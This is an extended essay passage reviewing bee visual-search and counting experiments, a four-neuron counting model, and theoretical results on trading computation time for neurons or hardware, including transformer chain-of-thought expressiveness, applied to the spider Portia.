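Honeybees are much easier to test than *Portia* because a forager that finds sugar water flies home to unload and returns for more. An experimenter can therefore train one bee to a set standard and then test it dozens of times. Bee researchers have used repeated tests to study whether an insect takes in a scene all at once or piece by piece, a question the *Portia* experiments have not settled.

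### Two tests for serial search

Both tests come from human psychology. In a visual search task, a person looks for a target among other objects, called distractors, and the experimenter varies the number of distractors. Suppose the person examines the objects one at a time, taking 50 milliseconds for each. With one distractor, the person examines 1.5 objects on average to find the target, which takes 75 milliseconds. With 15 distractors, the average is 8.5 objects and 425 milliseconds. If the person takes in all the objects together, the time doesn't depend on the number of distractors. People find a single yellow disc among blue ones this way, and psychologists say that the disc "pops out".

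The other test is to flash a picture too briefly for the eyes to move across it. An animal that has to inspect the picture part by part should fail.

Neither test is conclusive. A brain could process all the objects at once and still slow down as their number rose, if it divided a fixed capacity among them. Rising errors are weaker evidence of serial inspection than rising times, because each distractor is one more thing to mistake for the target, even for an animal that processes everything in parallel. And an animal might fail with a brief flash only because its eyes need longer to gather light.

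### Searching among coloured discs

In *Do honeybees detect colour targets using serial or parallel visual search?*, Spaethe, Tautz and Chittka (2006) trained honeybees to fly into a box and feed at a coloured disc on the back wall, which had 16 positions for discs. A grid of fine wire stood 5 cm in front of the wall, and the square the bee flew through counted as her choice. Once a bee chose correctly on at least 80% of her flights, the experimenters added 1, 3, 8 and finally 15 distractors.

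When the bees searched for a yellow target among blue distractors, or a blue target among yellow ones, they took longer and made more mistakes as the number of distractors increased, so the target did not pop out. In another experiment the wall always held 16 discs, of which one, two or four were targets. The bees made fewer errors when there were more targets, as expected if a bee inspects the discs one at a time and stops at the first target she finds. Decision time also fell, from 1.3 seconds with one target to 0.9 with four, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

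Each group contained only five or six bees, and the number of distractors always rose in the same order, so anything else that changed during the session would look like an effect of the distractors. Honeybees rely on colour vision only for objects that fill about 15 degrees of their view, and from the entrance the discs filled 12 to 15 degrees. The bees could probably still tell yellow from blue by the signal in their green receptors alone, but they may have had to fly closer to see the colours properly. A person with the same limit would also search one by one, so the bees' serial search may not be due to their small brains.

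### Careful bumblebees and hasty honeybees

In *Visual attention in a complex search task differs between honeybees and bumblebees*, Morawetz and Spaethe (2012) gave both kinds of bee the same search task, with nine positions and bitter quinine on the distractors. Honeybees went to the wrong place on about 20% of flights when the target was alone and on about 55% when it had eight distractors. Bumblebees were right 94% of the time, and their errors did not rise significantly with more distractors. Morawetz and Spaethe concluded that honeybees search in a serial-like way and bumblebees in a restricted parallel-like way. Because bumblebees have sharper eyes, the experimenters also tested them with discs small enough to be near the limit of their colour vision, and they still did much better than the honeybees.

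Both insects have roughly a million brain neurons or fewer, so neuron count alone cannot determine which kind of search an animal uses.

The evidence here that honeybees search serially is also weaker than the label "serial" suggests. With both species pooled, the number of distractors had no significant effect on decision time, so the evidence rests on errors, which are a weaker sign of serial search. Both species also did worst when the target was in the top row. With more targets, one is more likely to be lower down, and Morawetz and Spaethe think this explains why extra targets help, rather than bees stopping the search early. The same could be true of the 2006 result. *Strategies of the honeybee Apis mellifera during visual search for vertical targets* (Morawetz, Chittka and Spaethe, 2014) examined whether honeybees do badly with high targets because they follow a fixed search pattern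 or because of where they direct their attention.

The bumblebees took about 30% longer than the honeybees to decide. The two species had flown at similar speeds on their first exploratory flights, before they learned the task, so the difference was a response to the task and not a limit on flight speed. Morawetz and Spaethe offer two explanations. Both species may inspect the wall step by step, with the bumblebees doing it slowly enough to avoid mistakes, or bumblebees may process a wider area in parallel. Making honeybees fly more slowly would help to decide between these explanations, since under the first they should then make as few mistakes as bumblebees.

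Bees of the same species can also trade speed for accuracy. Chittka and colleagues reported in 2003 that bumblebees do this, and that penalizing mistakes with quinine made them significantly more accurate. Some individual bees are habitually fast and careless, others slow and careful. The fast ones collect more nectar where a mistake wastes little time, as in a tree full of identical blossoms, and the slow ones do better where the right flowers are few and scattered. As far as anyone knows, the slow bees have no fewer neurons than the fast ones. How long an animal takes therefore depends partly on the consequences of a mistake, which can be fatal for a spider that eats other spiders.

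### What a bee sees in a flash

In *Can bees see at a glance?*, Nityananda, Skorupski and Chittka (2014) controlled how long bees could see each picture, which nobody has done with *Portia*. They trained bumblebees to feed from small platforms in front of a computer screen, with sugar water at the correct pictures and quinine at the wrong ones. The pictures first stayed on the screen, then appeared in flashes of 100, 50 and 25 milliseconds. After each stage, they replaced the sugar water and quinine with plain water and recorded the share of correct choices, which would be 50% if the bees were guessing.

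| Task | Stays on screen | 100 ms | 50 ms | 25 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bar or no bar | 76% | 72% | 71% | 71% |
| Bar tilted one way or the other | 73% | 68% | 61% | 64% |
| Blue or yellow circle | 90% | 72% | 67% | 62% |
| Yellow or orange circle | 63% | 65% | 45% | 57% |
| Crab spider shape or circle | 63% | 53% | 42% | – |

Longer viewing time made no detectable difference to whether bees could see a bar, but it helped them considerably in telling blue from yellow. It mattered most for the spider shape. All ten bees learned to avoid the spider when it stayed on the screen, one learned when it was shown for 100 milliseconds, and none learned at 50. People and monkeys can sort whole scenes into natural and man-made after seeing them for 20 milliseconds or less.

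Nityananda and colleagues also calculated that a bee would have had to turn at over 1,500 degrees a second to sweep its gaze along the tilted bar during the shortest flash. That is more than three times the speed measured in earlier studies of bees. So bees can see simple features without moving, but the researchers suspect that bees need to move to see shapes.

The spider was a yellow silhouette on orange, the two colours that the bees found hardest to tell apart. Their failure to detect it at 50 milliseconds may have been due more to its faint edges than to its complex shape. At 100 milliseconds the bees could distinguish the two colours, so low contrast is a less likely explanation for their failure at that duration, though a thin yellow leg on orange is surely harder to see than a large circle. Testing a spider that contrasted strongly with its background would have settled the matter.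 The flashes also repeated every 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. Nityananda and colleagues thought that gap too long for a bee to combine one flash with the next, but a bee's working memory lasts for several seconds, so the successes at 25 milliseconds may be partly due to repeated looks.

### Counting one item at a time

The clearest films of serial inspection come from a number task. In *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020) made artificial flowers from white discs 7 cm wide with yellow circles or stars on them. Twenty bumblebees learned to tell one shape from three, and another 20 learned to tell two from four. In each group, half the bees found sugar on the larger number and half on the smaller. The experimenters varied the size and form of the shapes to keep the bees from relying on simpler cues than number. After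 12 training visits, the experimenters put plain water on every flower and filmed each bee for two minutes. The bees inspected 32 flowers each on average during that time.

All four groups learned their task. Bees that had to pick three shapes hovered longer before landing than bees that had to pick one, and bees that had to pick four hovered longer than bees that had to pick two. The extra time depended on the number of shapes rather than on whether the bees expected sugar, since they also took longer to reject a flower with many shapes than to accept one with few. The experiments on how many prey *Portia* can register did not measure how inspection time changes with number, so the claim that the spider registers prey one at a time rests on its general slowness.

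Limited eyesight does not seem to explain why the bees flew so close. The smaller circles were about 2 cm wide, and a bumblebee can see the colour of an object that fills roughly 6 degrees of its view, so the bees should have been able to detect the circles from about 20 cm away. Yet they flew to within a centimetre or two. However, detecting a yellow patch is easier than telling it apart from its neighbours, and flying close took little extra effort because the food was at the centre of the flower anyway.

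The bees did not stop at every shape before accepting a flower. On average, they stopped at 2.5 shapes on a four-shape flower and 0.5 on a one-shape flower. The analysis counted only stops longer than a fifth of a second, so it probably missed some shorter inspections. A bee that has to tell two shapes from four can also finish inspecting once it reaches the third. MaBouDi and colleagues accept that bees may take in two shapes at once, which would make the process partly parallel.

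They also found that bees returned less than 1% of the time to a shape they had already inspected, which they attribute to an accurate working memory. A simpler explanation may be that the bees crossed the flower without doubling back, so they would rarely pass the same shape twice even if they remembered none of them.

Serial inspection may not be limited to animals with small brains. In *Counting insects*, Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues (2018) note that cuttlefish, which have far larger brains than bees, also take longer to choose between two amounts of prey as the amounts become more alike. They treat such delays as a sign of serial evaluation.

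### A counter made of four neurons

If an animal looks at things one by one, how few neurons could it count with? Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, built a computer model to find out. A simulated bee flies 1 to 2 cm above the pattern, so close that it sees a patch only 1.2 to 2.3 cm across, like a torch beam moving over the page. The model has four neurons:

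1. The first responds whenever the patch becomes brighter or darker, which happens when the bee crosses the edge of a shape.
2. The second receives a strong signal from the first and feeds its own output back to itself. One crossing is enough to drive it close to its maximum, where it stays for a while.
3. The third also feeds back to itself but receives only a weak signal. Each crossing raises it a little, so its level reflects how many there have been.
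4. The fourth subtracts the third from the second. Its output starts high and falls with each shape the bee passes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the second neuron stays at 1 and each shape adds 0.06 to the third. The output is then 0.88 after two shapes, 0.82 after three and 0.76 after four. A bee looking for two shapes and not four can leave if the output drops below 0.8 and land if it reaches the end first. Vasas and Chittka used a threshold of about 0.8 and fed the network what a real bee would have seen along a filmed flight path. The model landed and left where the bee had. Reversing the rule makes the model prefer the larger number.

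The second test used a task in which real honeybees had learned to choose the smaller or larger of two numbers. No films of the bees existed, so Vasas and Chittka assumed a path that crossed each shape exactly once. The model matched the bees and also preferred an empty sheet to two shapes, which the bees had failed to do.

An earlier model that judged number from a whole image at once needed 480 units and 50 inputs, compared with four neurons in the serial model. The feedback in the second and third neurons is real reuse, since the same cells serve every shape in turn. But the comparison leaves out most of what the bee has to do. Many small cells feed the first neuron. Something has to steer the bee over every shape exactly once, detect when none are left, and reset the memory before the next flower. Vasas and Chittka say that nobody fully understands how bees avoid going back to an item.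 The network only adds up crossings from light to dark, and these match the number of shapes only because of the flight path.

They also set the strengths of the connections by hand. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* (2020) notes this, raises the question of how a circuit could learn such strengths, and reports counting with a single neuron. It is unclear whether real bees count in either way. According to the 2021 review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, almost nothing is known about how invertebrate brains handle number.

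The model becomes less accurate when it takes longer over the same shapes, because the third neuron's memory fades. Vasas and Chittka cite experiments in which a bee's working memory vanishes in under ten seconds, and they predict that a bee delayed in the middle of its inspection will underestimate the number of shapes.

### Five glimpses of a pattern

*Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* (2025) describes how bumblebees tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, which is the same cross turned by 45 degrees. About half of their first inspections were of the wrong sign, so they apparently could not tell the signs apart from a distance. They flew to within 1 to 5 cm and inspected part of the sign before landing. Honeybees had failed the task in earlier experiments, where they could not come so close.

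MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, built a simulated bee to explain how this movement might help. The bee passes sideways over a pattern and takes five overlapping glimpses. Each glimpse falls on 5,625 simulated light receptors, which feed 625 cells, then 250, then 50 in the lobula, the third processing centre behind a bee's eye. Signals from earlier glimpses take longer to travel, so all five reach a lobula neuron together. After exposure to pictures of flowers and other natural scenes, each lobula neuron comes to respond best to edges of a particular tilt moving at a particular speed. A simulated learning centre then links these neurons' activity to reward or punishment.

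Simulated bees that scanned the lower half of the signs at 0.1 metres a second, the speed of real bees, chose correctly at least 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% at three times that speed and to 60% without movement. Bees that scanned the whole sign were right only about 63% of the time, so looking at more of the pattern made them worse. Accuracy depended on looking at the right part, which MaBouDi and colleagues chose for the model from films of real bees. A real bee has to learn where to look, and any neurons it uses to do so are not included in the count of 50.

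The slow and fast simulated bees both took five glimpses, with the fast bee's further apart, so the slower flight was not a longer inspection in the sense that the time-for-neurons hypothesis requires. The stationary bee was at a disadvantage because its visual neurons had developed on moving input. A network that had developed on still pictures might have scored better than 60%.

The model uses the same receptors and the same 625 cells behind them for every glimpse, but each lobula neuron receives input from five cells in the previous layer, one for each glimpse. Separate cells therefore represent the successive glimpses before the brain uses the information.

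MaBouDi and colleagues also varied the number of lobula neurons. With 36, the simulated bees could still recognise a human face, as honeybees have done in experiments. With 16, they could tell simpler patterns apart but not faces, and with four they responded only to vertical and horizontal edges. MaBouDi and colleagues did not test whether the 16-neuron network could catch up with the larger one by taking more glimpses, as it would have to if time can replace neurons. Even the full network failed with patterns made of differently tilted bars in four quarters, which real bees can learn. MaBouDi's team suggests that the network needs a longer, more flexible flight and a working memory, which may well be right, but the memory would need its own neurons.

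Queen Mary University of London quotes MaBouDi as saying that intelligence is "not merely a function of brain size or processing power". The results with the plus sign support this, and the results with faces show that the number of neurons still matters.

### From bees to spiders

The flash experiment is the best evidence in insects that the same brain performs better with more viewing time, because the experimenters controlled that time. The benefit depended on the task, with none for the bar and a large one for the spider shape. But a still picture gave the bees both more time and the chance to move past it, so the gain may have come from either.

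None of this work shows that a shortage of neurons makes an animal inspect things in sequence. *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* argues that miniature brains have a greater need to inspect things this way, but it also mentions that individual chickens, which have much bigger brains than bees, develop their own set paths for approaching an object and fail to recognise it when something disrupts the path.

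A honeybee with 15 distractors in view took only 1.3 seconds to decide. If *Portia* had a twentieth of the neurons and needed 20 times as long, it would take 26 seconds. The water experiments counted only spiders that stayed on the tower for at least ten minutes. This comparison is rough, because choosing a route is a different problem from finding a yellow disc, but it suggests that serial inspection by a small brain does not by itself explain waits that long.

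The four-neuron counter may be the most useful model for the spider. If *Portia* chooses a route by a running total of its looks, which is consistent with Tarsitano and Andrew's recordings, a neuron like the third one in the counter could keep the total for each route. As in the bee, the animal's scanning movements would leave little for the neurons to compute. If the memory leaked as fast as a bee's, it would hold only the last few looks, so the spider should tend to go where it looked last, as most did in Tarsitano's 2006 study.

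## What theory says about exchanging time for hardware

The four-neuron counter for bees works because two of its cells feed their output back to themselves. This feedback, called recurrence, lets a network use the same units repeatedly, and any brain that traded time for neurons would need some form of it. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about what such reuse can achieve, but their proofs concern idealised machines, and the ways a spider differs from those machines can matter more than the theorems.

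### Unrolling a network

A network of 100 units, in which each unit sends its output to every unit including itself, has 10,000 connections, each with its own strength, or weight. At every step, each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the weights, adds up the results, and sets its new activity from the total. In this example, the network runs for 20 steps.

A feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input towards output, can do the same computation. It needs a separate copy of the 100 units for each of the 20 steps, with each copy sending signals only to the next. The resulting network has 20 layers, 2,000 units and 200,000 connections, and it produces exactly the same answer as the recurrent network. Each layer has the same 10,000 incoming weights. Engineers call this conversion "unrolling". In general, a recurrent network that runs for T steps is equivalent to a feedforward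 network with T layers that reuses the same weights at each layer.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) argue in *Going in circles is the way forward* that brains have many feedback connections partly because these add depth, meaning the longest series of transformations between input and output. A feedforward network's depth is fixed in advance, but a recurrent network gains depth by running for longer. The paper describes an image classifier that runs until it reaches a set level of confidence. By changing that level, its designers could make this one network about as accurate as each of three feedforward networks, for about the same amount of computation. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, also describes recurrence as a way to recycle limited resources over time.

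Although a loop can always be unrolled into a feedforward network, a feedforward network cannot always be folded into a smaller loop. If the 20 layers of a feedforward network do 20 different jobs with 20 different sets of weights, a loop of 100 units can replace them only if it stores all 20 sets and switches between them. The loop saves hardware only when the same operation is useful many times over, as when the eyes follow a rod one stretch at a time. Recognising a spitting spider and steering eight legs are different operations, so a spider could not save neurons by using one circuit for both.

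### How much a second worker helps

The standard way to compare few processors with many uses two numbers. The work, W, is the total number of operations in a procedure. The chain, D, is the longest series of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. If p processors share the procedure, the time they need, T_p, obeys

T_p ≤ W/p + D

The proof sorts the operations into D rounds, so that each operation needs only results from earlier rounds, and has the processors take each round in batches of p. There are at most W/p full batches in total, and each round adds at most one partial batch, so the computation takes at most W/p + D steps. It also takes at least W/p steps, because p processors can do at most p operations per step, and at least D steps, because the operations in the longest chain must run in order.

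Here are the limits for a procedure with 1,000 operations and a chain of 50:

| Processors | At least this many steps | At most this many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 150 |
| 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 51 |

A computation can always run on fewer processors. Halving their number at most doubles the time, and a single processor finishes in W steps. This is the best theoretical support for the hypothesis that thinking time can stand in for neurons. Adding processors helps only until there are about W/D of them, which is 20 in this example. Beyond that, most of the extra processors are idle, so a larger brain need not be faster.

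The length of the chain depends on the procedure, however, and a different procedure for the same problem may have a shorter one. In the house where each room holds a note naming the next room, extra people don't speed up the search if everyone follows the notes, but twelve people who ignored the notes and each searched a different room would find the keys within a minute.

Something similar applies to the rods in the detour experiments. A spider traces a rod with its eyes one stretch at a time. Suppose an animal could instead see every stretch sharply at once and had a group of neurons for each, which registered the stretch that came next. In each following round, every group could receive the connection registered by the group it pointed to, and so register the stretch two ahead, then four, then eight. A route of twelve stretches would take four rounds instead of twelve. The rods in the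 1997 experiments had about five stretches each, which would take three rounds, so even an ideal large brain would gain little there from tracing in parallel.

The bound also assumes that any processor can do any operation, that passing results between processors takes no time, and that there is enough memory for all the intermediate results. Neurons fit the first assumption poorly, because a neuron's connections largely determine what it does. A small brain may well lack the memory that the last one requires.

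### Parity

The parity of a string of zeros and ones says whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. Theorists like this problem because changing any single bit changes the answer. For a string of 20 bits, a serial machine can read one bit at a time and keep one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a one. After 20 steps that bit is the answer. (If the bits do not arrive in order by themselves, the machine also needs about five bits to remember its place.)

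Now suppose that a circuit has only two levels. The first contains AND gates, each of which responds to a particular combination of ones and zeros. The second is a single OR gate, which responds if any AND gate does. An AND gate that left out even one of the 20 bits would respond to both an odd string and the even string that differs from it in that bit, so the circuit would misclassify the even one. Every AND gate therefore has to check all 20 bits, and responds to exactly one string. Half of the 2^20 possible strings are odd, so the circuit needs 2^19 (524,288) AND gates.

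*Separating Circuits* (2021) presents this result and the version for circuits with more than two levels. Circuits with extra levels need fewer gates, but as long as the number of levels stays fixed, the gate count still grows faster than any power of the string's length. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) proves this in a language that lets a computer check every step.

Comparing half a million gates with one bit and 20 steps exaggerates the benefit of time, because the circuit needs that many gates only when it is limited to two levels. *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) includes the proof that a circuit with no limit on levels, built from two-input AND and OR gates that can also invert their inputs and outputs, needs exactly 3(n − 1) gates to find the parity of n bits, or 57 gates for 20 bits. Three gates find the parity of two bits, and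 19 such groups, arranged in a tree, handle 20 bits in five rounds. The serial machine uses a single group of three gates repeatedly. On this comparison, taking more time reduces the number of gates by a factor of 19.

Threshold units, which respond when their total input reaches a set level, resemble neurons more than AND gates do, and 21 of them can compute the parity of a 20-digit binary string. The first unit responds if the string contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on up to 20. An output unit then adds the odd-numbered responses and subtracts the even-numbered ones. If the string contains seven ones, units 1 to 7 respond. Four of these are odd-numbered and three are even-numbered, and the difference of 1 means "odd".

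A circuit can be even smaller if it is allowed a few mistakes. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) shows that a number of threshold units proportional to the square root of n is enough to compute parity correctly for 99% of n-bit strings. With 20 bits, keeping only the units for 5 to 16 ones gives the right answer for 99.8% of strings, because very few strings have almost no ones or almost all ones. A nervous system would therefore save only a modest number of neurons by computing parity serially.

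### Comparing two strings

Memory matters more when an animal sees one string of 1,000 bits, then another, and has to judge whether they are identical.

If the first string is gone when the second appears, the animal needs about 1,000 bits of memory. With only 999 bits, its memory could be in 2^999 states, but there are 2^1,000 possible strings, so at least two different strings must leave it in the same state. If one of those two then appears, the animal cannot tell whether it is the string it saw before. More time does not help, because its brain has kept no information that distinguishes the two.

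If both strings stay in view, the animal needs about 11 bits of memory. Ten bits hold its position in the string, since they can represent 1,024 positions, and one holds the bit it has just read from the first string while it looks at the second. It has to look back and forth 1,000 times, but it uses about 989 fewer bits than it would to memorize the first string.

A *Portia* on the tower can look again in the same way, and the direction of its eyes may help it keep track of how far it has got. After it climbs down, it has to remember whatever it will need.

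How much memory a spider needs depends on whether it knows in advance what question it will face. A spider that has chosen one of two rods needs only one bit to store the choice, although it also has to find the rod again. In the number experiments, the spider could not know that experimenters would swap the prey, so it had to remember a description of them. It seems to have remembered very little. A memory that holds only "one", "two" or "many" takes less than two bits.

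Short descriptions can work well if an occasional mistake is acceptable. An animal's wiring could define 20 groups of positions in the 1,000-bit string, with a coin toss deciding whether each position belongs to each group. The animal then has to remember only whether each group contains an odd or even number of 1s, which takes 20 bits. Identical strings always agree on all 20. Two different strings agree on any one group half of the time, and on all 20 about once in a million. An inherited list of prey types, which Cross and Jackson suggest *Portia* may use, would save memory in a similar way. Unlike random groups, though, it would make the spider always miss the same differences, as it missed the one between three and six prey.

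### Equal totals, unequal abilities

Popular versions of the hypothesis multiply neurons by time. Assume that a neuron updates its activity every 10 milliseconds. A nervous system of 100,000 neurons, about what anatomists counted in *Cupiennius*, makes 6,000 updates per neuron in a minute:

- Spider: 100,000 neurons × 6,000 updates = 6 × 10^8
- Mouse: 70 million neurons × 10 updates (a tenth of a second) = 7 × 10^8

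The totals for a spider thinking for a minute and a mouse thinking for a tenth of a second are almost equal, but they are a poor guide to what the two animals can do.

The most obvious difference is that the spider's neurons could carry out a chain of up to 6,000 dependent steps and the mouse's only 10. If a problem really needs 1,000 steps in order, the mouse could not solve it in its tenth of a second and would need ten seconds, just like the spider. The other differences favour the mouse. It has 700 times as many neurons in which to hold intermediate results at any moment. If each neuron in both animals has 1,000 connections, a round number used only for illustration, the mouse also has 70 billion connections to store what it has learned or inherited, and the spider has 100 million. Extra time cannot make up for knowledge that an animal has not stored.

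Taken literally, Watts's idea that the spider emulates a larger brain a little at a time would mean simulating the mouse's 70 million neurons in batches. The spider would have to remember the activity of every simulated neuron from one round to the next. Even at one bit per neuron, that is 700 times what 100,000 on-or-off neurons could hold if none were needed for the computation itself.

Time can still stand in for some neurons when a task breaks into parts and a short summary of each part is enough to do the rest. A small brain can then work on one part, keep the summary and reuse its neurons for the next. The four-neuron counter works this way, as would a spider that kept a running total of its looks at each route.

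### Buying memory with time

Computer scientists have found that time can replace some kinds of memory. The standard model is a Turing machine, the imaginary device with a paper tape that Watts also mentions. A machine that runs for t steps can fill up to t squares of tape, but theorists have known since the 1970s that another machine can get the same answer with about t/log t squares. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, lowered this to about √(t log t) and called the result very surprising. For a run of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4,500 squares instead of 50,000.

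Williams divides the run of t steps into blocks of b steps. To work out what happens in one block, the machine needs the results of only a few earlier blocks, and each of those depends on a few others, which gives a tree with the last block at its root. The machine recalculates blocks whenever it needs them instead of storing them all. The obvious way of doing this saves no memory, because the machine has to hold a block of results for every level of the tree. Cook and Mertz's 2024 algorithm needs only about one block's worth of memory plus a few extra bits per level. Smaller blocks take up less memory but make the tree taller, and the best compromise is a b of about √(t log t). Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, proved the matching result for circuits, so evaluating a circuit of a million gates also takes only a few thousand bits, again leaving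 out constants.

No physical machine could finish this simulation. With blocks of b steps, the time for a single calculation in the tree grows exponentially with b, which here is in the thousands. Williams leaves open whether memory can be saved with a smaller increase in time, and does not know how to extend the theorem to all machines that, like ordinary computers, can jump to any place in their memory.

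Both theorems also assume that the machine can keep consulting its input, which for Shalunov's theorem includes the circuit's wiring diagram. They concern intermediate results, which a machine can calculate again. It cannot recalculate the 1,000-bit string that has disappeared, because nothing is left to calculate it from. A spider on the tower could in principle save memory by repeating its work, but once it is on the walkway it can only repeat work on what it remembers.

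Extra time stops being useful at some point, even on the tower. A machine whose whole state takes up M bits can be in only 2^M states. Within that many steps it must return to an earlier state, and if the scene has not changed, it will then repeat itself forever. With 20 bits, this takes at most about a million steps.

### Deadlines and errors

Few animals reach that limit, because something else ends the calculation first, such as prey moving away or a predator arriving. For *Portia*, the slowest step may also be eye movement. A minute is long enough for 6,000 neural updates but, at the speeds Land measured, only 4 to 12 rotations of the retina. If each link in the chain requires a new look, an hour on the tower allows 240 to 720 links.

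Long chains also collect mistakes. Suppose that the serial parity machine updates its memory wrongly 1% of the time. An even number of errors cancels out, so the final answer is wrong when the number of errors is odd. For n steps the probability is (1 − 0.98^n)/2:

- 20 steps: 17%
- 100 steps: 43%

After 100 steps the machine does little better than guessing. Running the 20-step version three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error from 17% to about 7%, but it takes three times as long and requires extra memory to keep track of the answers.

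This sharpens De Agrò's view of small brains, in which extra neurons mainly supply memory and resistance to noise. A small, noisy brain working serially would need more steps and be more likely to make an error at each one. It could recover some accuracy by looking at the same rod many times, but only if the errors in those looks were independent.

### Problems that more hardware cannot speed up

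Some problems seem to have no procedure with a short chain of dependent steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people would speed up only the easy ones.

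Under their definition, a problem with an input of length n is parallel if circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n and a depth that grows no faster than some power of log n. Otherwise it is inherently serial. One candidate for an inherently serial problem is predicting a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all change at once. Eight rules set each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. For the set of rules known as Rule 110, nobody knows a way to predict a cell thousands of steps later that does much better than working through the steps in order.

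Most theorists believe that some problems a serial computer can solve in polynomial time have no fast parallel method, but nobody has proved it. The evidence is a large family of problems for which a fast parallel method for any one would give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time. No one has found such a method after decades of trying. Liu and colleagues also point out that the definition of an inherently serial problem concerns the worst case. Most of the examples an animal meets may be easy to solve in parallel, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

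A small brain with enough memory would be no slower than a large one on a problem of this kind, because the large brain would have to work through the same chain of steps. But Liu and colleagues describe how losing memory can lengthen a chain. A system that remembers a moving object's position and speed only has to take one more step to predict where the object will be next. If the object goes behind something and the system loses track of it, the system has to replay everything from the last reliable view. *Portia* also has to keep track of hidden prey, but the lure in the detour experiments hung still, so the spider's memory of the lure's position did not go out of date.

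A process can have many steps but only a short useful chain. Diffusion models, which produce images by cleaning up random noise a little at a time, may take thousands of steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if each step has a fixed depth, the whole process cannot solve inherently serial problems, however many steps it takes. A long wait on the tower could likewise consist of many looks that add little to each other.

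### What a chain of thought adds

The most detailed theorems about time and hardware in recent years concern transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them all through a fixed number of layers at the same time to produce the next token. The depth of one pass is therefore the same for short and long questions. When the model writes a chain of thought, it reads each new token back in and runs through the same layers again. This is a kind of recurrence in which the text takes the place of feedback connections.

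*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds, depending on how the number of extra tokens grows with the input length n.

| Extra tokens | What an idealised transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that fixed-depth circuits of threshold units can solve |
| About log n | Hardly any more |
| About n | Among others, any task that one reading with a fixed amount of memory can solve |
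| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The claim that extra tokens add real power depends on the same kind of unproven conjecture as the claim that some problems are inherently serial. The lower rows of the table also assume small changes to the usual design. Without extra tokens, a transformer probably cannot determine in general whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. Working out whether a particular rod leads to a particular dish, as a detour requires, is a small case of this problem. With about n² extra tokens, a transformer can solve the general problem by following the links.

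Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied transformers that store every number with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. Without a chain of thought, such a transformer cannot find the parity of a long enough string if its width grows no faster than a power of the string's length. With T extra tokens, a narrow one can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing down the output of one gate at a time and reading back the ones it needs. But the order of the gates, and which earlier results go into each one, must be built into the model.

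A very short chain adds nothing in this setting, because a wide enough circuit can check every possible version of it at once and pick the consistent one. A chain of ten binary tokens has only 1,024 versions, but each further token doubles that number, and so roughly doubles the hardware needed to check them all at once. A chain of 300 tokens has more versions than there are atoms in the observable universe.

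Li and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. One task was to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. They did well only when they could write down the order after each shuffle. Li and colleagues call this task inherently serial, but it doesn't meet Liu and colleagues' stricter definition, because combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, deals with 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds. The task is too deep for a fixed number of layers, which is a much weaker claim than that it is inherently serial.

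Extra steps do not help if they carry no results forward. Fan and Xiao (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove that if filler tokens or a repetition of the question replace the chain of thought, accuracy on serial tasks falls to what a shallow computation could reach, and to chance on the most serial ones. This holds regardless of how the model was trained. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) makes the related point that a transformer does a vast amount of parallel work on its tokens but can do little serial work unless it writes out intermediate steps.

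A chain of thought gives a model memory as well as time, because the model can reread every token it has written. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its chain can imitate any Turing machine, and the usual proofs store the machine's tape in the text. Part of the gain therefore comes from extra memory. A spider gains no such memory by standing still, although the scene in front of it can partly serve as external memory. Looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything, are closer to an animal's brain. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites results showing that they can do everything a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds.

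Li and colleagues also compared narrow and wide transformers. If the chain may grow as any power of n, a narrow model can solve whatever a wide one can by using a longer chain. If the limit on the chain is fixed, at n² tokens for example, a wide model can solve some problems that a narrow one cannot. So time makes up for width only when there is no deadline, but a hunter has limited time because its prey may wander off.

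## Experiments on AI models given more time

Theorems about trading time for hardware describe idealised machines, but AI researchers can measure the trade-off in real ones. They can change a model's size and its computing time separately, which nobody can do with a spider. They usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. They measure time by inference-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than the computation used to train it.

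### Serial and parallel ways to spend compute

| Method | What the extra compute does | Order of work |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chain of thought | The model writes more intermediate text and reads it back before it answers | Serial |
| Internal loop | The network passes its internal state through the same layers again | Serial |
| Many attempts with selection | The model answers the same question many times, and a vote or a checker picks one answer | Parallel |

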